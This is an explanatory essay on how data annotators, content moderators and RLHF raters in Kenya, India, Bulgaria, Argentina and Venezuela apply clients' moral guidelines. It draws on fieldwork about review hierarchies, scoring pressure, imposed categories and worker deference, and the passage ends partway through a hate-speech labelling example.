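# How data annotators and raters interpret moral guidelines: what fieldwork shows

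## What annotators, moderators and raters do, and where moral judgment enters

Data workers are people paid to label, moderate or rate material for technology companies. Machine-learning systems depend heavily on their output. A program that recognises pedestrians, hides obscene posts or declines to explain how to build a weapon learned to do so at least partly from examples that people had sorted. Most data workers work for an outsourcing firm or an online platform rather than for the company whose product they help build, and many live in Kenya, India or the Philippines. The company that orders the work is the client, and its written instructions for labelling each item are the guideline.

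Some guidelines, such as those for labeling scratches on car doors, raise no moral questions. But a guideline on obscenity, hatred or cruelty requires a worker to decide whether a particular picture or sentence fits a moral term that someone else chose, often someone in another country. Researchers disagree about how workers make that decision, and in particular about whether their own sense of decency affects it.

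### Three kinds of work

An annotator labels data that will be used to train or test an AI system. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes a project in Sofia in which annotators received photographs of damaged cars, picked the damaged part from a list (door, tyre, hood), outlined the damage and graded its severity.

A content moderator decides whether users' posts, such as a video of a street fight, stay on a platform. Platforms often also use these decisions to train their automatic filters, as Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, a study by academics and members of the African Content Moderators Union. Moderators are therefore annotators too, whether or not they have been told so. Of the 81 workers who answered the study's questionnaire, 78 had moderated content, and 18 of those had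 also labelled data.

A rater scores or compares an AI model's answers. For example, someone asks a chatbot how to tell an elderly father that he should stop driving, the model produces one blunt answer and one gentle one, and the rater picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a second model, the reward model, on many preference labels to predict which answers raters would prefer. Then they train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A few thousand choices can therefore affect replies to questions that no rater ever saw. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that each label records only a preference between two pieces of text, although developers want it to stand for something very broad.

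### From guideline to dataset

The damaged-car project in Sofia is a useful example because Miceli and colleagues observed it firsthand. They did several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two annotation firms, in Sofia and Buenos Aires, and held 24 interviews there and elsewhere in the industry.

A Spanish client sends a PDF with step-by-step instructions and example pictures, along with software it built for the task. Eva, the founder of the Sofia firm (all names are code names), calls the annotators into the office and explains the instructions in English. Ali, an annotator who also runs the project, translates for those who need Arabic, since the firm recruits refugees and migrants from the Middle East. Everyone tries the task at a desk while Ali walks around and answers questions. The annotators then work from home and send him their questions over a chat channel. He reviews the finished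 pictures every day. If two people keep labelling the same kind of dent differently, he brings them back in for what Eva calls an alignment meeting. Eva does the last check before the labelled pictures go to the client. Only she has any idea what they are for, and she believes it is an app for insurers.

The Buenos Aires firm was larger and had a longer process for resolving doubts. An annotator's question went first to a reviewer, then to a team leader, then to the quality assurance department, and finally to a contact person at the client's company. In quality assurance, reviewers and analysts check the labels. When Miceli and colleagues asked people to define quality, they heard much the same answer at every firm, that quality means doing what the client expects.

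*SAM 3* (2025), a paper on Meta's model for picking out objects in images, reports that the developers supplied detailed guidelines with many examples of correct and incorrect annotations, and that the vendor trained the raters on each guideline update and checked that they had adopted it. The paper also acknowledges that annotators may have "multiple valid interpretations" of what a phrase covers.

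For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), researchers interviewed people who build and label data for systems such as those in self-driving cars. One complained of a 140-page guideline, and another said that instructions were incomplete or altered by the time they reached the annotators. Nobody had defined which pedestrians counted as "relevant", so annotators interpreted the term differently. That disagreement was not moral. When annotators disagree about obscenity, some of the disagreement would likewise exist even if they shared the same moral views.

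The usual measure of such divergence is inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label, usually corrected for chance. The correction matters because two annotators who each mark 90 out of 100 pictures as harmless at random will still agree on about 82 of them, so raw agreement of 85 per cent would be barely better than chance. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-technology research reports its annotators, sorts the methods for handling disagreement into majority vote, an expert's ruling, a third annotator, discussion and a few others, including keeping all the answers. In the two firms that Miceli and colleagues observed, people mostly asked a superior instead.

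High agreement shows that annotators are consistent with one another, but not why. They may share a moral outlook, or the same reviewer may have been correcting all of them.

### Clients, outsourcing firms and platforms

The client and the worker rarely meet. The best recent count of the companies between them is in Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, which the Dutch research centre SOMO published in March 2026. Data from Crunchbase, a business database, show almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but their workers may be elsewhere. The count of 30 is a minimum because SOMO assembled it from press reports,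 union statements and company publications, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

Intermediaries come in two main types. Outsourcing firms, such as Sama in Nairobi, employ workers, usually under one roof, with team leaders and quality analysts above them. Crowdwork platforms list tasks online and pay workers per task as independent contractors. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan in Medellín who worked for five platforms at once and earned between five and 25 US cents a task. The type of intermediary matters for moral judgment because it determines whom workers can ask when they are puzzled. Workers at an outsourcing firm can ask a supervisor who sits nearby. In *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below*, Posada studied one platform through its Venezuelan workers. Moderators ran the platform's discussion channel, and one worker said they expelled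 him for asking a question.

India, the Philippines and Kenya became centres of this work for reasons that had little to do with anyone's moral outlook. According to *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), American and European companies first moved office work to cheaper regions of their own countries, and by the early 2000s better communications let them send much of it to India and the Philippines. India had a mature outsourcing industry, many graduates and widespread English, according to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ. The Philippines' language and post-colonial ties to the United States helped its firms expand from call centres into annotation and moderation.

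Nairobi had an educated English-speaking population and very high youth unemployment. It also had impact sourcing, which is outsourcing that recruits from poor or vulnerable groups and presents this as a social benefit. Leila Janah founded Sama on that idea in 2008. Pidoux and colleagues note that the Kenyan government has since promoted outsourcing as a remedy for youth unemployment.

Clients looked for cheap, literate, English-speaking workers, and those they hired in places like Nairobi or Manila brought their local customs to the job. Pidoux and colleagues found 17 firms in Africa's data-work industry, with operations in 43 of the continent's 55 countries and clients mostly in North America and Europe. They write that moderators there work with guidelines designed for "Anglo-Saxon contexts" that ignore the moderators' own social and political surroundings.

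Commercial terms also put pressure on individual judgment. In its consultations with workers and experts, GIZ found people who had only seconds for each item and had to maintain 98 or 99 per cent accuracy. Those figures come from testimony and earlier reports, so they do not describe the industry as a whole. Accuracy here means agreement with the answer judged correct in quality assurance, and a worker at Sama told Muldoon and colleagues that contract renewal was "purely based on the scores". Many platforms pay workers only if the client approves the result.

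Outsourcing firms can depend heavily on a single client, which makes them reluctant to argue with that client about what a word like "indecent" means. By Silva's figures, one client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in April after Meta gave notice that it was ending its engagement in Nairobi.

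### Four ways to settle an unclear item

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes annotation errors, which are labels that do not fit the stated guideline, from ambiguities, where several labels could be correct because the instructions are under-specified. A worker's morals might produce errors if she knows the rule and overrides it, but they have far more room to influence her labels when the instructions are ambiguous.

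In an invented case, workers follow a guideline to mark an image as sexually suggestive "if it shows a person in underwear or in a pose meant to arouse". The image shows a woman in a bikini standing ankle-deep in the sea, with her hands on her hips, smiling at the camera. A short caption in Swahili appears below it. The worker, who is in Nairobi, has a few seconds to decide.

She can read the rule literally. A bikini is swimwear, and wearing one in the sea is ordinary, so she marks the image as not suggestive. Even this takes some judgment, because "meant to arouse" refers to someone's intention, which she can't be sure of from the picture.

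She can also use what she knows of the place and the language. Perhaps the caption contains a phrase that a foreigner would take for a holiday greeting but anyone in her neighbourhood would recognise as an offer of paid sex, so she marks the image as suggestive. She is applying the client's rule using a fact the client did not have, and she may have no objection herself to bikinis or paid sex.

Or her own moral convictions may decide the label, and they can make her more lenient than the client as easily as stricter. If she grew up believing that a decent woman does not show her body to strangers, she may find the picture suggestive with or without the caption and label it that way. A colleague who spends his weekends at the beach and finds prudishness slightly ridiculous labels the same image harmless.

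Finally, she can guess what the client or the reviewer will accept. Last week a reviewer sent back two swimwear pictures she had marked as suggestive, and her score fell, so she marks this one as harmless, whatever she thinks of it. Miceli and colleagues found this habit even in a project with no moral content. A client had let annotators in Buenos Aires invent their own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, and the quality analyst said the team tried to imagine what the client would value most.

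In this example, literal reading and guessing lead to one label, while local knowledge and strict conviction lead to the other. The dataset will contain only the label, not how the worker reached it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that, in annotation methods generally, annotators do not keep track of which guideline they relied on for which item, so the connection is lost. A dataset full of strict labels is therefore weak evidence of strict annotators, since they may have had a strict reviewer.

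The four ways also blend over time. A worker who has lost points for following her convictions will start guessing, and after some months of corrections she may no longer feel that she is guessing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as an open question whether repetitive labelling changes labellers' preferences.

### Two rival claims

One claim about all this work is that the labels carry the workers' local moral sense, meaning the ideas of right, wrong, decent and offensive that they bring from their community, religion and upbringing. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) supplies a plausible premise for this claim, that any two annotators will differ over the same text because of their backgrounds and life experiences. If those differences pass into the labels, a filter may hide a teenager's holiday photo in Ohio partly because of what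 an annotator learned at Sunday school in Nairobi.

The rival claim is that labels reflect the client's view, because clients choose the categories, reviewers correct workers who deviate, and workers set their own morals aside. Miceli and colleagues call this top-down fixing of labels the imposition of meaning. Posada found a crude version of it in an introductory post for platform workers on a major technology company's project, which included the instruction "Drop your morals at the door." According to the same post, workers could release a task if its content made them truly uncomfortable, so the client made some allowance for conscience, but only as a reason to give up a task.

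Moral conviction in the bikini case supports the idea that the labels reflect a local moral sense, while guessing suggests that they reflect the client's. Literal reading also suggests that they reflect the client's, as far as the guideline's wording covers the case. Local knowledge comes from the worker's own community, but the worker in the example used it to apply the client's rule. Evidence that moderators draw on their culture therefore does not by itself show that they judge by its morals.

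Some of the disagreement stems from a project's purpose. Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish a descriptive approach, which encourages annotators to give their own beliefs, from a prescriptive one, which asks them to apply a single belief set out in the guideline. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* classifies content moderation as prescriptive. But this only tells us what the client intended. When a prescriptive guideline has gaps, workers have to fill them, and finding out how they do so requires observation. The question is still open for preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* asks whether professional raters "follow the instructions or their innate values" but does not answer.

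A third possibility is that some labels reflect nobody's values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often respond without holding any opinion. When they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A tired person with a few seconds per item might well answer without an opinion most of the time, and only occasionally from conviction or obedience.

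Evidence that labels reflect annotators' local moral sense comes mainly from experiments and surveys that compare annotators' backgrounds or moral values with their labels, and from ethnographies and interviews in which moderators explain their decisions by faith or duty. Evidence that labels reflect the client's view comes more from observation inside firms, instruction documents, workers' testimony and their own published research, and developers' accounts of how they train and check raters. Experiments in which nobody reviews or scores the annotators' work measure moral sense under conditions that few outsourced workers have. Fieldworkers can observe how work is reviewed, but only in firms that let them in, and Miceli and colleagues had to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could start.

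## Observation inside annotation firms: who decides what an item means

Miceli and colleagues watched people work at the firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia to learn who decides what an item shows, and at what stage. They concluded that annotators' own judgment has little influence, because labels mostly follow decisions that people above them have already made. Most earlier research had attributed biased labels, and the biases models learn from them, to annotators' prejudices, but Miceli and colleagues thought this explanation left out the workplace.

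Their choice of firms made this easier to see. They preferred companies with traditional management to crowdwork platforms because a clear hierarchy would help them trace a label back to a person. They also expected tensions over power to be more prominent among workers from vulnerable groups, and both firms practised impact sourcing, the deliberate hiring of people from such groups. The firm in Buenos Aires employed around 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of 1.70 US dollars an hour. The firm in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers paid per picture. Because the researchers picked these two firms for their hierarchy, they couldn't use them to judge how common such hierarchies are. But they also interviewed managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin, who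 described similar layers of review.

The researchers used grounded theory, a method of building a theory from field notes and interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis. They tagged passages with 28 short codes, such as "briefing", "control" and "clients", grouped the codes into seven broader categories, and chose one central idea to connect them, the imposition of meaning. That last step is openly interpretive. Another team might have given more weight to "team agreement" or to "struggle over meaning", a code for moments of subversion by labellers. In the three projects the researchers describe at length, there is some agreement within teams and no subversion.

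### Cars, petrol stations and faces

When the researcher asked Ali why the client in the damaged-car project needed the pictures labelled, he said he did not ask about this. He thought the client's instructions normally contained everything the team needed, and he kept telling the annotators during practice that the work was easy. Eva, the founder, was less sure. Two people can disagree about where a scratch ends or how bad a dent is, and she thought such differences caused more trouble than laziness did. Her remedy was "the standardization of everyone's understanding". Outsiders can't judge how much room the client's list left for disagreement, because the client considered the list a strategic advantage and asked the researchers not to publish the details.

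The petrol station project in Buenos Aires started with no list of categories. A large local company was looking for a supplier and had given the same test job to several annotation firms. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst tried to count every vehicle that drove in during an hour of camera footage. Some of them soon lost track. The team leader suggested settling on categories first, and they quickly agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. The annotators then proposed pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and the analyst approved them. They also wondered whether an SUV was just a car, and whether an ambulance needed its own category.

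This is the study's clearest example of annotators' own judgment entering a dataset, and they did not enjoy it. Elisabeth, the reviewer, said they were not used to this kind of ambiguity. She recalled an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client told the team that everything was wrong. She concluded that she "had been wrong all along" rather than that the client had a different purpose in mind.

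For the third project, a Bulgarian computer vision company sent the Sofia firm photographs for a face recognition model for mobile phones. The pictures looked like they came from somebody's phone and included selfies, a family group and a child holding a cat. Eva did not know where they came from or whether the people in them knew about the project. The annotators received a short email with instructions to draw a box around each face and label it by sex (male or female), age (from baby to old man or old woman) and ethnicity. The seven options for ethnicity were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Annotators also added five keywords of their own to each image.

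The list oddly mixes a racial term with several nationalities. A Nigerian in Lagos has no place on it unless the annotator counts him as an African American. Syrians and Iraqis have no obvious place either, although about 98 per cent of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East. An annotator labelling photographs of her own family would have had to decide whether they were Caucasian. The age bands also overlap, so a sixteen-year-old counts as both a girl and a woman.

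None of the annotators complained about this. When the researcher told Ali that she would have trouble telling whether a person was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes, where there were supposedly wrinkles, and told her that everything was clear. He remembered the adult band as starting at 15, although it started at 16 in the email. He said nobody on the team had asked him any questions about the project, which made it easier to manage than others. The annotator who chose the keywords found most of them "pretty obvious".

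### Why the labels seemed obvious

Miceli and colleagues explain this with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to sort and name things in a way that other people accept as simply how things are. A school that divides its pupils into "gifted" and "ordinary" has this power if, after a few years, teachers and parents talk as though the school had discovered the two groups. Bourdieu called such classifications arbitrary, meaning that they serve the purposes of whoever draws them up, and someone with other purposes would have drawn them up differently. A company that builds phone software, for example, may find it convenient to sort faces into seven ethnicities, though nothing about human faces requires that number.

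The researchers report that annotators took the categories to be self-evident and assumed that managers and clients knew better than they did which label was correct. Even when a classification went against their values, annotators thought that whoever was paying had the right to decide. This deference affected interpretation most clearly in the petrol station case, where nobody had given the team any categories, but the team still asked what the client would want rather than what was in the footage.

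Part of this has a more mundane explanation. People routinely sort strangers by sex and rough age, and most would find it easy whether or not anyone had power over them. Annotators also had practical reasons to welcome instructions. Several in Sofia said their deadlines were hard to meet, and workers at both firms found the job easier when the client gave them clear rules and few classes. A freelancer paid per picture earns nothing for time spent wondering what "Caucasian" means. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy oriented workers as well as constraining them.

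The best evidence for their argument comes from Eva. She called the face project one of the most controversial her firm had taken on, and she thought it important to raise moral questions about such work. But she expected that clients would not want to spend time or money on them, and when annotators were unsure of a label, she said, "we usually obey everything that they say". Anna, an intern who was assessing the firm's social impact, suspected that clients preferred a supplier that didn't ask too many questions. The firm applied the seven categories even though Eva had moral doubts, excellent English and direct contact with the client. Her case is clearer than Ali's, where it is hard to know whether there was any objection for the client's view to override.

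### Counting and skipping in India

Unlike the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia, those in India often took their doubts to each other. In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2024) report on 160 hours of observation between June and August 2022 at two outsourcing centres they call Veera DF and Chandra DF, in smaller cities and towns. Annotators there checked road signs for a mapping system, matched products for price comparisons and drew outlines around buildings. One team watched video from shops without tills and corrected the bill when the software failed to track what a customer had taken. Chandhiramowuli, who was at Google Research at the time, comes from the region and speaks the local languages. She sat beside annotators as they worked and talked with 30 of them, at their desks, over lunch and on the bus.

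An annotator who could not tell whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back would tilt her monitor towards a neighbour and ask. In one video, three children ran between the aisles of a shop grabbing things, which the adult with them then put back. Three or four annotators each followed one child, and they decided together whether the bill was right.

The centres had no way to record this. Their records attributed each verdict to one person and treated it as either correct or an error. If a quality checker changed a verdict, the original counted as the annotator's mistake. Team leaders watched the hourly counts, and one announced that annotators who had not done 25 tasks in the hour could not go to lunch. Managers scored each annotator's performance from one to four, based on productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". Goodwill covered, among other things, how compliant an annotator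 was, whether she helped her teammates and how often she took unplanned leave.

Clients had the final say over the pace. When a new kind of task arrived, annotators tried it for an hour or so, then the centre proposed a target and the client accepted it or pushed for more. In one mapping project, the team thought 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client wanted 60 to 70. That would cut the time for each item from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60, and the first thing annotators give up will probably be asking a neighbour about an item.

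At Veera DF, an annotator named Teju had to decide whether two products were the same, but she could not tell whether one was a film or a video game. Her colleagues took turns reading the descriptions, and none of them was sure. One colleague, Ram, told her to skip it, saying that the managers would call a meeting and lecture them if their accuracy fell.

The scoring gave Teju a reason not to assign that product a meaning, and nobody else imposed one. If many annotators do the same and nobody else picks up what they skip, the finished dataset will have fewer unclear items than the world does, and the client's categories will seem to fit better than they do. Accuracy figures, such as the 99.5 per cent that Chandra DF gave for its own quality, won't reveal this because they don't count the items that annotators avoided. As Chandhiramowuli and colleagues point out, the client had sent such items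 to people because its software could not resolve them, so the scoring discouraged the judgment the client was paying for.

The Indian annotators used a good deal of discretion, much of it collective, and the client controlled their work mainly through time and scores. A client can shape a dataset this way without ruling on particular items. This complicates the picture from Buenos Aires and Sofia of whose values end up in labels.

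### Friends, patrons and contractors

Shestakofsky (2018) studied how people on both sides of such an arrangement lived with it. *Working Algorithms* describes his 19 months at a San Francisco startup he calls AllDone, an online marketplace where customers could find a plumber or a wedding photographer. He was a doctoral student and did the research while working there full-time as an intern. The fieldwork took place in 2012 and 2013, according to *Working with Algorithms*, a conference paper on the same firm. In a post for the CASTAC blog, he counted about 20 employees in the San Francisco office and 200 contractors who worked from their homes across the Philippines. Managers called the contractors the company's "human machine", and their routine tasks supported the software or stood in for it.

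*Cleaning up data work* (2024), an article from the same research, examines the moral side of this arrangement. The managers knew it looked questionable, and they tried to make their dealings with the contractors fun and friendly, which obscured the vast inequality between them. The contractors treated the managers as benevolent patrons and themselves as grateful dependants, which reinforced the managers' sense of responsibility for the contractors' well-being.

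The contractors' gratitude had a use, though it may also have been sincere. A woman who thanks her manager for the work may mean it and also be reminding him that her family depends on it. This makes workers' expressions of contentment harder to interpret. It may also make disagreement harder, since someone who has called her manager a benefactor will find it awkward to tell him that his instructions are wrong. That last point is a guess, because the contractors' tasks at AllDone gave them little occasion for moral objections. The firm also dealt with its contractors directly, not through an outsourcing firm, and the fieldwork took place well before companies began hiring raters to compare chatbots' answers.

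### What disagreement could cost at Sama

Muldoon and colleagues did their fieldwork in April and May 2023 at three Sama centres, two in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda. They watched the production floors, held 46 interviews, and compared Sama's claims about impact sourcing with what workers and managers told them. They studied working conditions and did not examine how annotators settle doubtful labels, but the conditions they found affect what a worker risks by disagreeing.

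| What Sama claimed | What Muldoon and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| It pays a living wage. | Some base salaries were below the living wage that Sama's own staff had calculated. One Kenyan payslip showed 23,805 shillings a month, against a recommended 27,469. |
| It offers secure and dignified work, and managers said most employees might be on yearly contracts. | Most workers they spoke to had contracts of one or three months, and some contracts lasted a week. Between projects people waited without pay, sometimes for months. |
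| It prepares workers for later careers. | Many workers valued the general skills they had learned, but Sama had recently had little success in placing them in better-paid jobs elsewhere. |
| It invests in women. | Workers said that managers let pregnant women's contracts lapse to avoid paying for leave, and that some managers demanded sex in return for a job. |
| It hires people shut out of formal employment. | Sama's own figures for Nairobi supported this, but managers in Gulu preferred graduates because they learned the work faster. |

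The short contracts matter most for moral judgment. Suppose a reviewer rejects a label that an annotator believes is right, and her contract ends next week. She can argue and risk seeming difficult, or she can change the label. Workers feared losing their contracts if they complained, and one said that managers answered complaints of fatigue by reminding people that the client might leave. Workers also knew that Sama could easily replace them. Senior managers estimated that 40,000 people had applications pending at any given time.

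Sama's software also recorded whether each worker was productive, idle or "out of focus", which meant looking at another website or browser. An annotator who opened a new tab to check an unfamiliar word would presumably have counted as out of focus.

Managers also had to guess what clients wanted. Many felt they had to enforce this discipline because they believed clients would demand it. The quality analyst in Buenos Aires guessed which vehicle categories a client would value, and Sama's managers guessed how much pressure on workers a client would expect. In both cases, they acted on their guesses without the client having to ask.

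Sama arranged most of the interviews, so the researchers also found current and former employees on their own. Some of these had lost their jobs and had reason to be angry, but others complained too, and the researchers checked payslips. Workers also told them that Sama was among the better employers in the trade. Between August and November 2023, Sama gave the researchers evidence that it had extended the standard contract to 12 months, raised base pay to the living wage and stopped using the screen monitoring software. Fairwork, the project behind the research, scores companies on their treatment of workers, and it raised Sama's score from zero to five out of ten. The findings therefore describe the company as it was in the spring of 2023.

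### What the annotators' silence could mean

In Sofia and Buenos Aires, annotators hardly ever questioned the labels. If they agreed with them, the dataset reflects their view as much as the client's, and "imposition" is a strong word for how the labels were set. The labels reflect only the client's view if the annotators disagreed but kept quiet.

Limited English may explain part of the silence in Sofia. Miceli and colleagues interviewed the annotators there in English, which most of them spoke at a low to medium level, and report that some simplified their answers and often could not go into depth. One annotator spoke entirely through a colleague who translated. Eva, who had helped to select the interviewees, had overestimated their English. Ali's insistence that everything was clear may have been his considered opinion or as much as he could say. The researcher had also asked him how he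 could tell a person's age, which is a separate question from whether anyone should sort strangers into seven ethnicities. Anna doubted that people at the firm had the vocabulary to explain such things across languages, and she had never heard any of the refugees ask about them.

In Buenos Aires, the interviewer and workers were all native Spanish speakers, so a language barrier can't explain why Elisabeth deferred to the client. But the cases she and her colleagues discussed were about things like SUVs. The only project in the study with real moral content was also the one where the researchers had the most trouble understanding the workers.

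The Indian study avoided both problems because Chandhiramowuli could speak with the annotators in their own languages and spent days sitting next to them. She constantly heard them express doubts, mostly to one another. Ram's advice to Teju suggests why a manager might hear fewer of these doubts. The refugees in Sofia may have had similar conversations, but most of them worked from home, where no researcher could overhear them.

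Fear of the consequences can also keep people quiet, as it did at Sama. Elisabeth, however, said she had been mistaken, not that she had given in. If she meant it, she had come to agree with the client, and a researcher who arrived afterwards would have found no conflict.

An experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could give the Sofia annotators the same photographs without the email and ask them to describe the people in their own words, or give them a different list and see whether they defended the old one. Miceli and colleagues did neither, and Chandhiramowuli and colleagues tried nothing similar with their product matchers. Both teams used ethnography, which worked well for finding out who makes the final decision once somebody raises a doubt, but it is a poor way to find out how often annotators privately disagree with a label and apply it anyway.

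### From dents to insults and chatbot answers

Miceli and colleagues limit their results to image annotation at impact sourcing firms. The Buenos Aires company also moderated content, but none of the three projects they describe involved moderation. The Indian teams dealt mostly with shops, products and maps. Sama's main business was also computer vision, although the workers Muldoon and colleagues found independently included some who had moderated content for Meta. Few people feel as strongly about whether an SUV is a car as they do about blasphemy or adultery, so it is not surprising that researchers who watched this kind of work saw little moral conflict.

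There is some reason to expect the same result for harmful text, because an outsourcing firm that moderates posts can organise the work in the same way, with written guidelines, reviewers, scores and short contracts. If Teju skips a video game to protect her accuracy, she would probably hesitate to defend an unpopular reading of an insult.

But the deference in Sofia and Buenos Aires depended partly on a belief that the client knew best. The client understood the product and had sometimes collected the images itself. That belief is sensible for satellite pictures, but much less so for a slang insult in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya. If the annotator in Nairobi passes her question to a team leader, who passes it to a contact in California, each person may well understand the phrase less than the one before. The contact can still make the final decision, but he has to rely on the annotator's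 explanation of what the phrase means and how bad it is, so her judgment affects the label.

The amount of checking also matters, because an annotator's convictions can remain in labels that no reviewer looks at. Chandra DF checked every task in its shop project, at its own expense. In the petrol station project, each annotator counted one kind of vehicle, and the quality analyst worried that the team had too few reviewers to verify the counts and that the client would not pay for cross-checking. Annotators may also be more willing to lose a point over a post they find vile than over a dent.

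Model answers are even harder to fit into this account, because a client may want the rater's own opinion. If the client asks her which of two replies to a grieving widow is kinder and tells her to answer honestly, she obeys the client by following her own moral sense, as long as nobody marks her answer against an expected one.

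## Interviews and instruction documents: what guidelines tell annotators to see

Some clients ask workers for their own opinion but may still check the answers. In the guideline for one rating task, the client told workers "We value your individual opinion". A few lines later, it warned that it would ban workers who gave poor responses and would not pay them.

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) analysed 210 instruction documents to find out how clients wanted data workers to interpret pictures, posts and search results. They also conducted 55 interviews, mostly with data workers, and several weeks of observation. They took the word *dispositif* from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for a network of texts, habits, institutions and objects that makes one way of seeing the world appear normal.

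The guidelines came from an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires and from three platforms, which the researchers call Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub, with workers in Venezuela. The firm appears to be the one that Miceli and colleagues observed in 2019, so the Venezuelan material is the better check on their earlier findings. Some workers shared their instructions, and the researchers found other instructions online or while doing tasks themselves. Guidelines collected this way can't show how common any particular rule is.

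### Categories from somewhere else

Clients had written many of these guidelines as if everyone lived in the United States. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, so a worker in Caracas would have had to label her own Spanish as foreign. The examples of a "mail truck" all showed United States Postal Service vehicles.

For a face recognition task, workers had to sort people by race as "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" or "Ambiguous". They could choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. This made little sense to many of the Latin American workers. Plenty of Venezuelans have European, African and indigenous ancestors, and a worker could record that mixture only by marking the person's race as one she could not identify. In a task that sorted faces by sex, the choices were "Male", "Female" and "Other", and "Other" was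 for boxes with no face in them.

On Workerhub, annotators also had to mark images as racist or not. One image showed cartoon figures in kippahs (Jewish skullcaps) inside an oven. Miceli and Posada considered it clearly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to count this kind of content as racist. Perhaps the client had a separate task for antisemitism. Even so, a worker who considered antisemitism a form of racism had to give an answer she believed was false.

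Miceli and Posada suggest that clients borrowed their protected groups from American law mainly to reduce legal risk, but they infer this from the wording of the guidelines. They have firmer evidence for the general influence of business needs. Dean, an engineer at a German computer vision company, told them that his team translated what its customer wanted into labels, and that "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." That definition is sensible for badly drawn boxes around cars, but when workers label racism, it means that their moral disagreement is also treated as noise.

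Some mismatches did not involve values. Yolima, who worked for Tasksource, made most of her mistakes when labeling bathrooms, because the platform had a different label for what she called a shower.

### What disagreement cost on the platforms

Unlike the annotators in Sofia, the Latin American workers could speak to Miceli and Posada in their first language, and some voiced objections.

Gonzalo labelled hateful posts for Workerhub. He said that the client's examples were simple and the real posts were not, so he had to decide from the context what counted as hate. But the client had its own standard and would mark him wrong if his label didn't match it. He thought a Latino would find a sentence like "kick the latinos out" hateful but the client would not. He did not say which label he chose in such cases.

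The platforms' software checked workers' answers but not their reasons. It gave people some items twice and treated inconsistent answers as spam, and it compared other answers with labels the platform already had. Miceli and Posada also gathered from workers, and from earlier research on another platform, that the software compared workers with one another and took the most common answer as correct. An annotator who marks an insult as hateful because she recognises it may therefore score no better than one who clicked the wrong button.

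A low score could cost workers money. The Venezuelans earned about 20 US dollars a week on average, and the platforms paid out only once a worker had accumulated between five and 12 dollars. Anyone banned before then lost the money. Juan, another Workerhub worker, found that he could not open his account. He did not ask why in the platform's discussion channel because he believed the platform banned people for asking. His story is good evidence that workers were afraid to raise questions, but weaker evidence that platforms punished moral objections, since he never learned why he was locked out.

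In Buenos Aires, the clearest moral objection was to producing data rather than labelling it. A client wanted pictures of genuine and forged identity documents, and workers had to photograph their own and their relatives' cards, which made some of them uneasy. A manager said he had to convince them that nobody would use the cards for a crime, but that he couldn't explain much of the client's idea because the firm had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

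Workers could sometimes avoid tasks they found objectionable. Estefanía disliked pornographic content and did such tasks on Clickrating only when friends recommended one. Carolina, who worked on the same platform, said she had no such choice because so few jobs were open to Venezuelans. If workers who strongly object to pornography avoid it when they can afford to, the people who label it will be more tolerant or poorer than the workforce as a whole.

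### One hate speech rule, read in Ohio and Mumbai

One of Workerhub's hate speech guidelines gave workers two labels to choose from, "Hate Speech" and "None". They had to choose "Hate Speech" if a text contained "discrimination, disparagement, negativity, or violence" against someone because of a "protected attribute", or if it referred to a hate group.

If a history teacher posts that the Ku Klux Klan once marched through her town, this makes her post hate speech when taken literally, because she has referred to a hate group. The client presumably did not want that and relied on workers to realise it. The client assumed that workers knew which attributes were protected, and under whose law. Miceli and Posada point out that American law does not protect people on the basis of economic class. The client also assumed that workers could tell from a short text why its author wanted to exclude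 someone.

Suppose two annotators, one in Ohio and one in Mumbai, see an invented advertisement that reads "Two-room flat to let, vegetarians only". The annotator in Ohio decides that diet isn't a protected attribute. He imagines a landlord who can't stand the smell of bacon, and he chooses "None".

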